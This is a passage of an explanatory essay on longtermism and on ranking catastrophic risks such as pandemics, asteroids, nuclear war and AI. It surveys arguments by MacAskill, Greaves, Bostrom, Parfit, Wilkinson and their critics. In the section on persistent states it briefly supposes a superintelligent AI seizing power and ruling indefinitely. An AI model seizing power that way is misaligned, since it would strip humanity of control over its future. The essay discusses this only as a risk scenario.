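# Longtermism and the ranking of global catastrophic risks: triage for the present or concern for distant futures?

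## What longtermism claims, and what it means to rank catastrophes

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go well should be a key moral priority today. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord coined the word around 2017, and the view took shape within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, contrast it with familiar appeals to think ahead about climate change or poverty, which concern the next few decades or perhaps the next century. Longtermists think that the right thing to do today may depend on effects thousands or even millions of years away.

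Yet longtermists spend most of their effort on dangers that could strike within decades: nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, described the average biosecurity project at two of the movement's funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the now defunct FTX Future Fund, as an attempt to prevent pandemics in the next 10 or 30 years. He gave the same range for work on nuclear war. This was his impression, not a published count, but longtermists describe their work in much the same way. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Longtermism*, says the view's main upshot is that extinction risks need urgent attention now, though people often mistake it for a call for more long-term planning. And MacAskill, in *The Case for Longtermism*, an essay for the New York Times in August 2022, recommends measures that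 a health ministry might buy without considering the distant future: monitoring wastewater for new viruses, better protective equipment for essential workers, and far-ultraviolet lamps that sterilise a room.

Alexander thinks that someone who cared only about people now alive would nearly always draw up the same list. In a reply beneath Alexander's post, MacAskill allowed that this might be true but said he did not think so.

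### Three premises, and two strengths of conclusion

The case for longtermism has three premises: future people matter, there could be very many of them, and we can affect how their lives go.

Longtermists often support the claim that future people matter with an example from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, which 80,000 Hours retells. Someone leaves broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, and a hundred years later it wounds a child. Hardly anyone thinks the delay excuses the litterer. The example is persuasive about harm to people who will exist, but it leaves open whether anything is lost when people never come to exist, as would happen after extinction. Philosophers still disagree about that.

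MacAskill calculates that 99.5% of human life would still lie ahead even if humanity lasted only as long as a typical mammal species, about a million years, and world population fell to a tenth of its present size. 80,000 Hours assumes 8 billion people per century for the 500 million years that the Earth may remain habitable, which gives about forty quadrillion future people, or some 400,000 for every person who has lived so far. Both calculations show how large the future could be if nothing cuts it short, and neither is a forecast.

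MacAskill admits that his biggest reservation about longtermism was practical. Even if future generations matter, he did not see what anyone could do for them. He changed his mind after learning about events in the near future that could shape everything after them. Most of what people do has effects that soon become impossible to trace. Extinction is the main exception because it is permanent, so preventing it this century would make a difference to every later century. 80,000 Hours lists other ways to help future generations, including research, building up money and institutions for later use, and trajectory changes, which are lasting improvements in how good the future is if humanity survives. It has less confidence in trajectory changes than in preventing extinction. Longtermists therefore focus on the dangers of the next few decades, because they think that is where they can influence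 the far future.

Longtermism is the view that the long-term future is *a* key moral priority, and strong longtermism is the view that it is *the* key priority. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, define the strong view as the claim that impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today. Someone can accept the weaker view and still give a great deal of weight to poverty or disease; 80,000 Hours, for example, denies that only future generations matter. The strong view also requires believing that the best available benefits to the far future are much larger than the best available benefits to the present, which Greaves and MacAskill try to show.

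In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill said that he promotes the weaker claim in his 2022 book. He was more confident of it, and he thought that accepting strong longtermism would mostly lead to the same actions, given how little the world now spends on them.

### What counts as a catastrophe

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. Writers set different thresholds, so a probability of "global catastrophe" means little until the reader knows how many deaths the forecaster had in mind. An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse, or a permanent bad state. The concept comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) distinguishes four forms. Humanity could die out before it reaches technological maturity, which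 is roughly the greatest attainable productivity and control over nature. It could survive but stagnate permanently. It could reach maturity in a hopelessly flawed condition, or reach it in good condition and then ruin its prospects.

A nuclear war that killed most people but left survivors who rebuilt would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Bostrom thinks we might expect survivors to rebuild even after a complete collapse of civilisation, and that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse must explain why recovery would fail. MacAskill is more pessimistic, warning in his essay that we might never recover from an all-out nuclear war. How we classify such a war therefore depends on a guess about whether the survivors would rebuild. A worldwide totalitarian regime that never ended, however, would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed comparatively few people in coming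 to power.

The classic argument that this distinction matters is in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Everyone agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before, but Parfit asks which difference is greater, and he expects most people to choose the one between peace and the 99% war. If only the number of deaths matters, they are right, because out of 8 billion people the 99% war kills 7.92 billion and killing everyone adds another 80 million. Parfit believed that the difference between 99% and 100% is very much greater. Civilisation began a few thousand years ago and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so a war with no survivors might destroy nearly all of the history that humanity could have had.

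He thought that two groups with little else in common would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would count the loss of future happiness. Others, who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, would mourn the loss of future science and art, and of progress towards a just world.

Parfit's comparison depends on the unstated assumption that the surviving 1% would recover. If those 80 million people died out over a few generations, the two wars would have much the same outcome. Parfit also did not derive his judgement from a finished theory. A few pages earlier, he concedes that he has not found the principle that would explain our obligations to future people without absurd results.

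### When the danger strikes, and when the value is lived

People who argue about longtermism often confuse when a danger would strike with when people would live the lives that hold most of the value at stake.

A catastrophe can happen soon and still cause most of its losses in the distant future. Suppose that a nuclear war kills everyone in 2040. That date is well inside the century or so that Greaves and MacAskill call the near future, and the 8 billion or so victims would have lived most of their remaining years in that century too. But if humanity would otherwise have lasted a million years, nearly all of the lives that the war prevented would have begun after it. With malaria, both the danger and the losses are near, since it kills people now and the years it takes are years of this century. Both are remote with the slow warming of the Sun, which nobody is raising money to deal with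 and which will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable.

The dangers that concern longtermists might kill people alive today, including some critics who take "long-term" to mean worrying about the year 30,000. Alexander makes this point bluntly about AI. The far future can still be part of the case, because a danger ten years away can owe most of its importance, on a longtermist's accounting, to lives a thousand years away. The date of the disaster determines only whether people now alive are among the victims. One still has to work out how much weight they carry in the total, and whether that weight alone would justify the expense.

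### Expected value

People usually work this out by calculating expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Alexander gives a convenient example with two options. He counts poverty as a tenth as bad as death, so the result for each option is in deaths averted or their equivalent.

- Lifting 1 billion people out of poverty, for certain: 1 × 1 billion × 0.1 = 100 million.
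- A 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill 10 billion people: 0.01 × 10 billion × 1 = 100 million.

Someone who counts only the living should be indifferent between the two. A longtermist also counts the later generations who would never exist if the war happened, and so strongly favours preventing it. Alexander admits he rigged the figures to produce this disagreement, and he doubts that anyone will ever have the option of saving a billion people from poverty with certainty.

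Options with equal expected value can also differ in how likely they are to achieve anything, and many people care about that difference. Money spent on preventing the war achieves nothing 99 times in 100. Most people can accept that when the chance is 1%. As the chance shrinks and the potential benefit grows, fewer of them are willing to choose by expected value alone. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the willingness to do so however small the chance becomes.

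### Triage, and how far the analogy goes

The model for ranking under scarcity comes from medicine. When more casualties arrive than the staff can treat, doctors start with the people for whom prompt treatment makes the most difference, who are not always the worst injured. Patients who will recover unaided can wait, and so can those whom no treatment would save.

Effective altruists sort the world's problems in a similar way, usually by scale (how much good solving the problem would do), tractability (how much progress extra effort would make) and neglectedness (how little money and attention it already gets). Neglectedness matters because the first million dollars spent on a problem tends to do more good than the thousandth million. 80,000 Hours reports Toby Ord's claim that, by some measures, the world spends more each year on ice cream than on reducing the risks to future generations.

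Bostrom rates the seriousness of a risk by three variables, which are its scope (how many people it threatens), its severity for each of them, and its probability. These cover scale but not what anyone can do about the risk. A case he mentions in passing shows why a triage doctor would want to know that too. A disturbance in the vacuum of space, triggered in a remote galaxy a billion years ago, could arrive at any moment and destroy us all. Its scope and severity could hardly be greater, but it rightly gets no money because no one has any idea how to stop it.

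Scarcity, urgency and treatability matter in ranking catastrophic risks, as they do in hospital triage. Researchers' time is scarce, so a career spent on pandemics is not spent on malaria. A danger that may arrive in ten years is more urgent than one due in two hundred because it leaves less time to prepare. People who accept the same list of dangers can still rank them differently if they disagree about treatability, for example about whether governments will listen on nuclear weapons.

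The analogy with triage breaks down over evidence. A doctor can see the patients and has treated similar wounds before. No one has seen an engineered pandemic kill billions or humanity go extinct, so people ranking these risks must first judge whether each threat is real. They cannot learn much by experiment either, since, as 80,000 Hours concedes, nobody can run a randomised trial with the end of the world. The probabilities are therefore judgements, and informed people differ enormously over them.

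Bostrom adds that when a scientific analysis gives a disaster an extremely small probability, the chance that the analysis contains a hidden flaw can easily be larger than that probability. Most of the real risk may then come from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. This is a fair warning against false comfort, but it is hard to say where it stops applying, since one could raise it about almost any reassuring result.

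Medical triage also differs in that everyone on a doctor's list is alive. Longtermists and their critics disagree partly about whether people who do not yet exist belong on the list, and medical practice cannot settle that question.

### Where the idea came from

Concern about extinction is older than Parfit, who cites the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick as holding that the destruction of mankind would be the greatest conceivable crime. But later readers took up Parfit's comparison of three outcomes, and the EA Forum's *Derek Parfit* entry credits it with moving many effective altruists to work on extinction risk.

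Bostrom turned the comparison into a field of study. In 2002 he analysed scenarios of human extinction and related hazards as existential risks. In 2003 he argued that even slightly changing the probability that humanity eventually settles space matters more than any change in when it does so. He concluded that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their priority "number one, two, three and four", as quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry. In a 2012 article, published in Global Policy in 2013, he claimed that many theories of value support this priority and proposed, as a rule of thumb, maximising the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

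Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) estimated the odds of individual dangers and put the total risk of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) presented the weaker version of longtermism to general readers, and discussed at length both changing a society's values and ensuring its survival. Parfit had asked how bad extinction would be; by 2020, writers on the subject were also asking how likely it was, what could cause it, and how soon it could happen.

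### The positions, and what divides them

Strong longtermists think dangers should be ranked mainly by their effects on the far future. Others, including Alexander, think that in practice the lives of people alive today are reason enough to prevent catastrophes, and that talking about distant generations only invites needless objections. Some longtermists are concerned with more than survival. MacAskill fears that people might succeed in controlling advanced AI and then use it to lock in bad values, which he thinks could destroy a large part of the future's expected value.

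Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, distinguish two versions of longtermism by their scope. The standard case is that reducing a small set of risks is worth a great deal in a small set of choices. A farther-reaching version, which attracts many longtermists and worries many critics, holds that there are many ways to improve the far future, and that these determine the value of our options in nearly every choice we make.

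Some sceptics of longtermism think we are clueless about the far future, meaning that we have no adequate basis for judging whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. Some refuse to let a tiny chance of an enormous good outweigh a large and nearly certain one. Others object that longtermists neglect people who are suffering now. People don't divide neatly into camps, because a person can think the distant future unforeseeable and still want the government to prepare for a pandemic.

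Three questions account for most of the disagreement. One is how likely the catastrophes are. The less likely they are, the weaker the case for preventing them based only on people alive today, and the more a defender of prevention must rely on the benefits to future generations.

Another question is whether counting future people changes the ranking or only makes the numbers larger while leaving the order the same. Alexander thinks it rarely changes anything in practice. MacAskill answers that any such agreement between the two rankings could easily break down as more money goes into the work or as the evidence changes.

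The remaining question is whether work on catastrophes takes resources from people harmed today. MacAskill stresses that the same work often helps both present and future people. Giving up fossil fuels, for example, would protect future generations and also save some of the millions of people who die each year from air pollution. 80,000 Hours likewise argues that preventing a pandemic or an AI disaster would benefit most people alive today, but it grants that resources are limited and that focusing on future generations means giving many urgent present needs a lower priority than they would otherwise have.

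## The view that the far future decides the ranking

The case for ranking dangers by their effects on the far future goes back to two papers by Bostrom, "Astronomical Waste" (2003) and "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority". He argues that the future could contain so many lives that even a minute cut in the risk of losing it is worth more, in expectation, than almost anything else we could do. Greaves and MacAskill rebuilt this argument with explicit premises and dollar figures. A version of their paper appears in the collection that Greaves and colleagues edited.

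### Value and duty

Greaves and MacAskill defend two theses. Axiological strong longtermism is a claim about which options are better (axiology is the theory of value). It covers only the most important decisions that people face today, and it has two parts:

- any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future;
- any such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

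Deontic strong longtermism is the claim that people ought to choose such an option in those same decisions. Someone can accept the claim about value and reject this one about duty, since many people think it is sometimes permissible, or even required, to do less than the best.

The thesis is about how a society or a philanthropist should spend money that could go to any cause, and which career a person should choose. Greaves and MacAskill leave open whether it also holds for other decisions, such as whether to have a child.

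To establish the claim about value, Greaves and MacAskill have to find one way of spending money whose expected benefits a century or more from now far exceed the best that money can do sooner. For the short-term comparison they use insecticide-treated bednets, ignoring any effects the nets might have on later centuries. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that nets save a life for about $4,000 on average, or 0.025 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill admit that some more speculative project might beat nets even in the short run, but they think the gap is wide enough that a large correction would not change their conclusion.

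### The size of the future

If humanity stays on Earth for another million years, with 10 billion lives per century, then 100 trillion (10¹⁴) people are still to come. Greaves and MacAskill take this scenario and several larger ones from the researcher Toby Newberry. Settling the Solar System would allow 10²⁷ lives, and settling the Milky Way would allow 10³⁶. Conscious digital minds, if they are possible, would raise the last figure to 10⁴⁵.

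Nobody knows which of these will happen, so the argument uses the expected number of future lives. A 50% chance that nobody comes after us only halves that number, while a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies the Earthbound figure by a hundred. Nearly all of the total therefore comes from the largest scenario one is unwilling to rule out. A 0.01% chance of settling the Milky Way contributes 10³² lives by itself.

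Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, which they call their main estimate. They sympathise with readers who do not want the whole case to depend on tiny credences in speculative scenarios, so they add a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted one of 10¹⁴. One way to reach the low estimate is to give settlement of the Solar System a one-in-a-billion chance and rule out any wider settlement. The restricted estimate assumes that humanity stays on Earth. In *Summary*, a digest of the paper, Thornley gets the same 10¹⁴ from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

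### States that persist

A vast future is irrelevant to today's decisions if nobody can affect it. Greaves and MacAskill use the term "washing-out hypothesis" for the claim that the differences we make fade so quickly, in expectation, that near effects always dominate. They accept this for some decisions, but their exceptions involve "persistent states", conditions that the world tends to stay in for an extremely long time once it enters them. If the world could soon settle into either of two such states, one much better than the other, and someone can shift the odds toward the better one, the benefit of that shift lasts as long as the states do.

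Extinction is the clearest case, since humans are most unlikely to evolve a second time. Greaves and MacAskill argue that survival is persistent too, because humanity can expect to last a long while if nothing kills it off early. Even on the restricted estimate, cutting the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives. On the main estimate it is worth ten quadrillion. (Critics doubt both that humanity would last so long and that anyone can foresee such effects.)

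Their other example is a world controlled by an artificial superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking. The AI might seize power, or an authoritarian ruler might use it to crush all opposition and then hand power over to it. Because software can copy itself and does not age, such a regime could last as long as civilisation. Unlike extinction, this could leave an enormous number of people alive, and the loss would be that their lives went badly.

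### What $100 buys

The calculation for pandemics is the easiest to follow. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the chance that a pandemic would cause human extinction within a century. Their three methods gave results from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill discard the method with the highest result as flawed and take the geometric mean of the other two results (the square root of their product).

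1. The chance of extinction from a pandemic this century is about 1 in 22,000.
2. Spending $250 billion on stronger health systems cuts that chance by 1% of itself, which is 1 in 2.2 million.
3. Since $250 billion is 2.5 billion lots of $100, each $100 cuts the chance by about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶.
4. Multiplying by 10²⁴ future lives gives roughly 200 million lives per $100.

Greaves and MacAskill start from a 1 in 150 million chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide will hit the Earth this century. They assume that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would cut this chance by a twentieth. Finding the remaining large asteroids would cost at most $1.2 billion and would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 300 billion. For AI, they assume a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century, and suppose that $1 billion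 of well-aimed spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes, lowering the risk by 1 in 100,000.

| Expected lives per $100 | Main estimate (10²⁴) | Low (10¹⁸) | Restricted (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

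On the main and low estimates, spending on any of the risks is more cost-effective than spending on bednets. On the restricted estimate, only AI spending is, although pandemic spending comes close. Pandemic spending breaks even with bednets at about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ expected future lives. Passing that point doesn't require assuming space travel, because a 1% chance of the forty quadrillion future people on Earth that 80,000 Hours counts would be enough. But pandemic spending would then be only about three times as cost-effective as bednets, which is far too small an advantage for the far future to decide everything.

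Asteroid detection has the best evidence, because astronomers have counted asteroids for decades, but it ranks last in the table. AI ranks first, though Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports this result. They defend their 0.1% figure for the risk as highly conservative because surveys of experts tend to put it between 1% and 10%. They offer only their own estimate for the claim that $1 billion would prevent one catastrophe in a hundred.

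Greaves and MacAskill give an example of assumptions pessimistic enough to favour bednets over AI safety. In it, the risk from AI is 0.001%, a billion dollars removes only 0.001% of that risk, and 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake. Spending on AI safety then saves 0.001 lives per $100. They consider this combination of assumptions unreasonable but concede that others will disagree.

The figures also reflect conditions in 2021, when Greaves and MacAskill could find only one major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, spending under $30 million a year. They are not sure that strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best such projects.

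### No discount for time

Future lives can outweigh present ones in this way only if each counts for about as much as a present life. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, hold that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens. The Oxford philosopher Hayden Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, compares date of birth to race, sex and nationality. He thinks a person's well-being has the same value whether they are born in 1960 or 2960.

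Economists routinely discount future money for reasons that longtermists can accept. Later generations may be richer, so that an extra dollar does less for them, or they may never exist. Pure time preference, by contrast, counts a person's well-being for less merely because it comes later. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest rate of pure time preference would defeat their argument. For example, if humanity continues forever at 10 billion lives per century and well-being is discounted at 1% a year, all the lives from 2126 onward count for no more than about 3.7 billion present ones. Even the AI figure then falls to 0.004 lives per $100, below the figure for bednets.

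Nearly all moral philosophers reject pure time preference. Economists are more divided. In one survey of specialists in discounting, 38% agreed that the rate of pure time preference should be zero. A milder alternative is to favour our contemporaries, much as people favour their families. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any plausible favouritism is strong enough to matter. On their main estimate for pandemics, we would have to value our contemporaries more than seven billion times as much as later people for bednets to be the better option.

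### Whether extinction deprives anyone

The asteroid and pandemic figures also depend on the assumption that adding happy people to the world is good. Classical utilitarians accept this because they want to maximize total well-being. People who hold person-affecting views reject it because they think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and a person who never exists cannot be worse off. On a strict view of this kind, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but the absence of later generations is no loss. Stopping an asteroid or a pandemic then has no far-future benefit, and only the benefit to people who would exist anyway counts.

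Some people hold a milder version of this view, in which creating happy lives has a little weight, though less than improving existing ones. On the main estimate, even a tiny weight multiplied by 10²⁴ is a large number. Others hold that creating miserable people is bad but creating happy ones is neutral, and some of them may conclude that extinction would be best.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that the value of work on AI does not depend on adding people. If the world would have a large population with or without a superintelligent ruler, the work affects only how well those people live. They make the same reply to anyone who expects the future to contain more misery than happiness.

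How well this works depends on how one treats changes in who exists. Any policy that alters the course of history also alters who meets whom and when they conceive children. Within a few generations, a world with well-run AI and a world with badly run AI would have different inhabitants. On a "narrow" person-affecting view, the two worlds are then incomparable, and the AI case fails along with the others. On a "wide" view, one pairs people in one world with people in the other and compares their lives, so the world with better lives counts as better. Greaves and MacAskill reject narrow views because they make so many outcomes incomparable.

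Even someone with a wide person-affecting view cannot use the AI row of the table unchanged, because its 0.1% covers every AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, including those that leave nobody alive. Only catastrophes that leave a large and badly treated population behind would count in full, and Greaves and MacAskill do not estimate what share those are. Someone with this view can therefore be a strong longtermist, but only by relying on the row with the least evidence, and their concern would be more for better lives than for survival.

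### From what is best to what we ought to do

Greaves and MacAskill use what they call a stakes-sensitivity argument to get from the claim about value to a claim about duty. People ought to choose an option that is close to the best when a great deal of value is at stake, the option violates no serious moral constraint and the personal sacrifice is fairly small. They think that decisions about charity and careers today meet all these conditions. The principle sounds reasonable, since most people would tell a lie to save a life and accept limits on luxuries in wartime. Greaves and MacAskill deny that it justifies atrocities, because the most serious constraints may be absolute and there is nearly always a morally acceptable way to achieve the same long-term good.

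In *Staking Our Future*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen attacks a broader version of the idea from the 2019 draft of their paper, which he calls the Stakes Principle. Under this principle, when the stakes are high enough, constraints and personal prerogatives become insignificant, and one ought simply to do what is best. His counterexample comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for its remaining hour. Many people think we ought to rescue Jones however many viewers we annoy.

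Mogensen rejects the possible reply that rescuing Jones is also the better outcome, which would make value and duty agree. Sparing a large enough crowd a pain slightly milder than Jones's would be better than sparing Jones, sparing a larger crowd something milder still would be better again, and so on down to the annoyance of missing some football. If "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), then continuing the broadcast is better than rescuing Jones, given enough happy viewers. We still ought to rescue him, however much value is at stake in the broadcast.

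The obvious retort, running the same chain with "ought", fails because "ought to do this rather than that" is not transitive. Mogensen shows this with a case from Johann Frick, who based it on one of Frances Kamm's. You ought to divert a runaway train from five people onto one person, killing her, rather than let the five die. You ought to let the five die rather than push her in front of the train, which would stop it but maim her and leave her with a life barely worth living. Yet it is not true that you ought to divert the train and kill her rather than push her, since pushing her leaves her better off and nobody else worse off.

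This is a good argument against the Stakes Principle as Mogensen states it. Whether it damages longtermism is less clear, because longtermists want to save lives, whereas the football fans stand to gain only a trivial benefit. But on the AI figures above, $4,000 gives each future person about one chance in 25 billion of a better life. If a minute chance of a large benefit counts as a trivial benefit, then a donor who chooses AI safety over bednets is giving trivial benefits to a vast number of people while someone else dies.

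### Adding up small claims

Heikkinen (2022) develops the point about trivial benefits in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*. He sorts moral views by what they imply when we can save either one person from a grave harm or many people from a lesser one. Full aggregators add up the claims on each side, so enough small harms always outweigh a large one. Non-aggregators always help whoever would suffer most. Partial aggregators add up harms only when they are similarly serious, so they would save ten people from severe disability rather than one from death, but would never let someone die to cure any number of headaches.

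Heikkinen imagines Lisa, who has a million dollars from a will to spend on medical treatment. She can save one life now, or set up a foundation that will treat minor ailments for hundreds of years and help at least a million people. On a fully aggregative view, she should choose the foundation if it helps enough people. On the other two views, she should save the one life, even though the foundation does more for the long run. Heikkinen thinks this conflict is so serious that longtermists would do better to argue against the rival views than to look for a version of longtermism that fits them.

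Greaves and MacAskill answer that refusing to add up small chances would also rule out duties that people plainly have. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to make only a tiny difference to any particular person, as could someone deciding whether to vote, join an important protest or cut their carbon emissions. In at least some of these cases, people plainly have a duty to act. In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill concede that none of the examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people, which is where a critic would expect the analogy to fail. Discounting claims because their probabilities are tiny could also weaken the case for bednets, since nobody knows in advance which child a net will save, but each user's risk of dying from malaria is far larger than one in 25 billion.

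Partial aggregation has difficulties too, and Heikkinen grants that they are severe in cases that involve risk or repeated choices. He adds that most of the longtermist project could continue even if longtermists lost the argument about duty, because effective altruists want to know what would do the most good more than whether they are obliged to do it. This reply answers only objections about duty. Someone who thinks no number of headaches is as bad as a death will also dispute the longtermist claim about value.

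Mogensen also argues that if the people who benefit would not otherwise have existed, we may have no duty to bring about the better future. Greaves and MacAskill reply that governments clearly ought to act on climate change, even though most of its expected damage falls on people not yet born and any policy against it changes who they will be.

### Tiny chances of enormous goods

Someone who could save a thousand lives for certain might instead be offered a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble would save a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it would almost certainly save no one, and the thousand would die. Philosophers call people who would take the gamble fanatics. Greaves and MacAskill think the objection that they are fanatics in this sense is one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail, and they offer two replies.

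One argument, which draws on work by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, is that avoiding fanaticism has serious drawbacks. Swapping a certainty of saving a thousand lives for a 99.9% chance of saving vastly more seems an improvement, as does swapping that for a 99.8% chance of saving vastly more again. After 999 such swaps the chance of success is one in a thousand, and if each swap is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, this long shot is better than the original certainty. With smaller steps, the chain can continue to any probability above zero. To avoid the conclusion, someone must refuse one of the swaps, and so hold that no gain, however large, could make up for that small loss of probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and show that it leads to extreme risk aversion in some cases.

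The other reply is that the probabilities are not so tiny. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks wearing a helmet is fanatical. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a society that spends $1 billion on AI safety has one chance in 100,000 of averting a catastrophe. They admit that the reply is weaker for an individual, since a $10,000 donor's share of that effort has one chance in ten billion of doing so.

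Their other examples do not fit this reply as well. By their own figures, $250 billion of spending on pandemics has a one in 2.2 million chance of preventing extinction, and the asteroid survey has a one in 300 billion chance. Only AI exceeds the cyclist's threshold, again on the weakest evidence. The estimates of future population also contain a second small probability. If the low estimate depends on a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System, the chance that the pandemic money saves humanity and that humanity goes on to settle the Solar System is about one in two quadrillion. The restricted estimate avoids most of this problem, but on that estimate only AI beats bednets.

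Greaves and MacAskill tentatively conclude that fanaticism does not undermine their case. They suspect that our intuitions about very small probabilities are unreliable, and psychologists have given some reason to think so. They also list the cost-effectiveness figures, cluelessness and fanaticism as the weakest points of their argument.

### The cost of rejecting longtermism outright

Many critics think they can dismiss longtermism without examining any of these numbers, because they suppose it follows only from utilitarianism or from counting possible people as if they were real. Wilkinson asks what else critics must give up if they claim that longtermism would be false even if the future were vast and we had real means of improving it. He chooses a comparison that favours the critics. Their option is certain to benefit everyone now alive, while the longtermist option has at most a one-in-a-thousand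 chance of improving the future, and can do so only by changing who will live in it.

He begins with a case that involves no risk. There is one present person, and there will be two future people. A great life scores 1 and an okay life scores 0.

- If we favour the present, the present person scores 1, and two future people, Ann and Ben, score 0.
- If we favour the future, the present person scores 0, and two different future people, Carl and Dora, score 1.

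Critics may well prefer the first outcome, which is better for the present person and worse for nobody who would exist in it. But suppose it makes no moral difference which people have which lives. Then the second outcome, with scores of 0, 1 and 1, is exactly as good as a third outcome in which the present person scores 1, Ann scores 1 and Ben scores 0. The third outcome has the same people as the first, and it is better because Ann is better off and nobody is worse off. By transitivity, the second outcome, which favours the future, is also better than the first.

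Anyone who resists this conclusion must reject at least one of three assumptions: that people's identities are irrelevant, that making one person better off and nobody worse off is an improvement, and that "better than" is transitive. Critics with person-affecting views will readily reject the first, so Wilkinson replaces it with the weaker assumption that we can always rank two outcomes containing the same number of people. He constructs a third outcome so that the three form a ring, in which each is related to the next as favouring the present is to favouring the future. If favouring the future is never better, all three must be equally good. Improving one life then breaks the tie, which makes favouring the future better after all.

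Critics have slightly more room to resist in cases involving risk, since they can accept timidity. But Wilkinson has a further argument for cases in which the same people will exist whichever option we choose. Each future person could have either a great life for certain, or one chance in a thousand of a fantastic life and otherwise an okay one. The gamble gives every person higher expected well-being if the step from great to fantastic is more than 999 times as large as the step from okay to great. It is then hard to see how the gamble could be worse overall, though nothing that longtermists now fund promises lives that good.

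Wilkinson's results make it hard to reject longtermism on philosophical grounds alone, though he does not claim to have shown that it is true. He concludes that critics would do better to dispute the facts, such as how large the future will be and whether anyone can improve it. He extends most of the results to cases in which improving the future also makes it more populous, with the modest assumption that one more excellent life does not make an outcome worse. But both futures in these comparisons contain people, so someone who thinks that adding happy lives is neutral can accept all of this and still deny that an empty future is worse than a full one.

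### Extinction against near-extinction

Accepting strong longtermism on the total view drastically changes triage. Parfit's 99% and 100% wars show how, if we assume for now that the survivors of the first would recover completely. The first war kills 7.92 billion people. The second kills 8 billion and also prevents all future lives, which makes it some 12,600 times worse on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate and about 126 trillion times worse on their main estimate.

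Ratios of this size can reverse a ranking. Even on the restricted estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 100 million lives. Cutting the risk of the 99% war by a full percentage point, a reduction ten thousand times as large, is worth 79 million. A strong longtermist with a fixed budget would therefore spend it on reducing a remote risk of extinction rather than the risk of a likelier disaster that would kill nearly everyone.

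But the survivors of a nuclear war that killed 99% of people might not recover. If there is a 1% chance that they would die out or never rebuild, and so lose the future, extinction is only about a hundred times worse than the war. This holds on all three estimates of the future's size, because a larger future raises the expected loss from both. Such a war would rank level with an extinction-level pandemic if it were a hundred times as likely, leaving aside which is easier to prevent.

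## The case for preventing catastrophes for people now alive

Governments routinely use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on saving their citizens' lives. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They conclude that the US government should spend far more on preventing all three, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

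They name two forerunners. Richard Posner, an American judge, used cost-benefit analysis to argue for more spending on catastrophic risks in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Seth Baum, who researches such risks, argued in a 2015 article that we can justify doing more about them without appealing to the far future.

Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, a newsletter essay prompted by MacAskill's 2022 book, presents the same idea for a general audience. In its example, someone working on bednets discovers a new malaria parasite that is very likely to wipe out humanity within the lifetimes of people now alive. The discoverer would have to convince everyone that the parasite was real, but would not have to convert them to a philosophy. The essay likewise treats the dispute over AI as a disagreement about facts.

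The parasite is an easy case because extinction is so likely. Shulman and Thornley deal with much smaller chances, so they have to ask what prevention costs and what it is worth.

### The value of a statistical life

Cost-benefit analysis values a safety measure by what people will pay to lower their own risk of dying. Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $1,180 to cut their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $11.8 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

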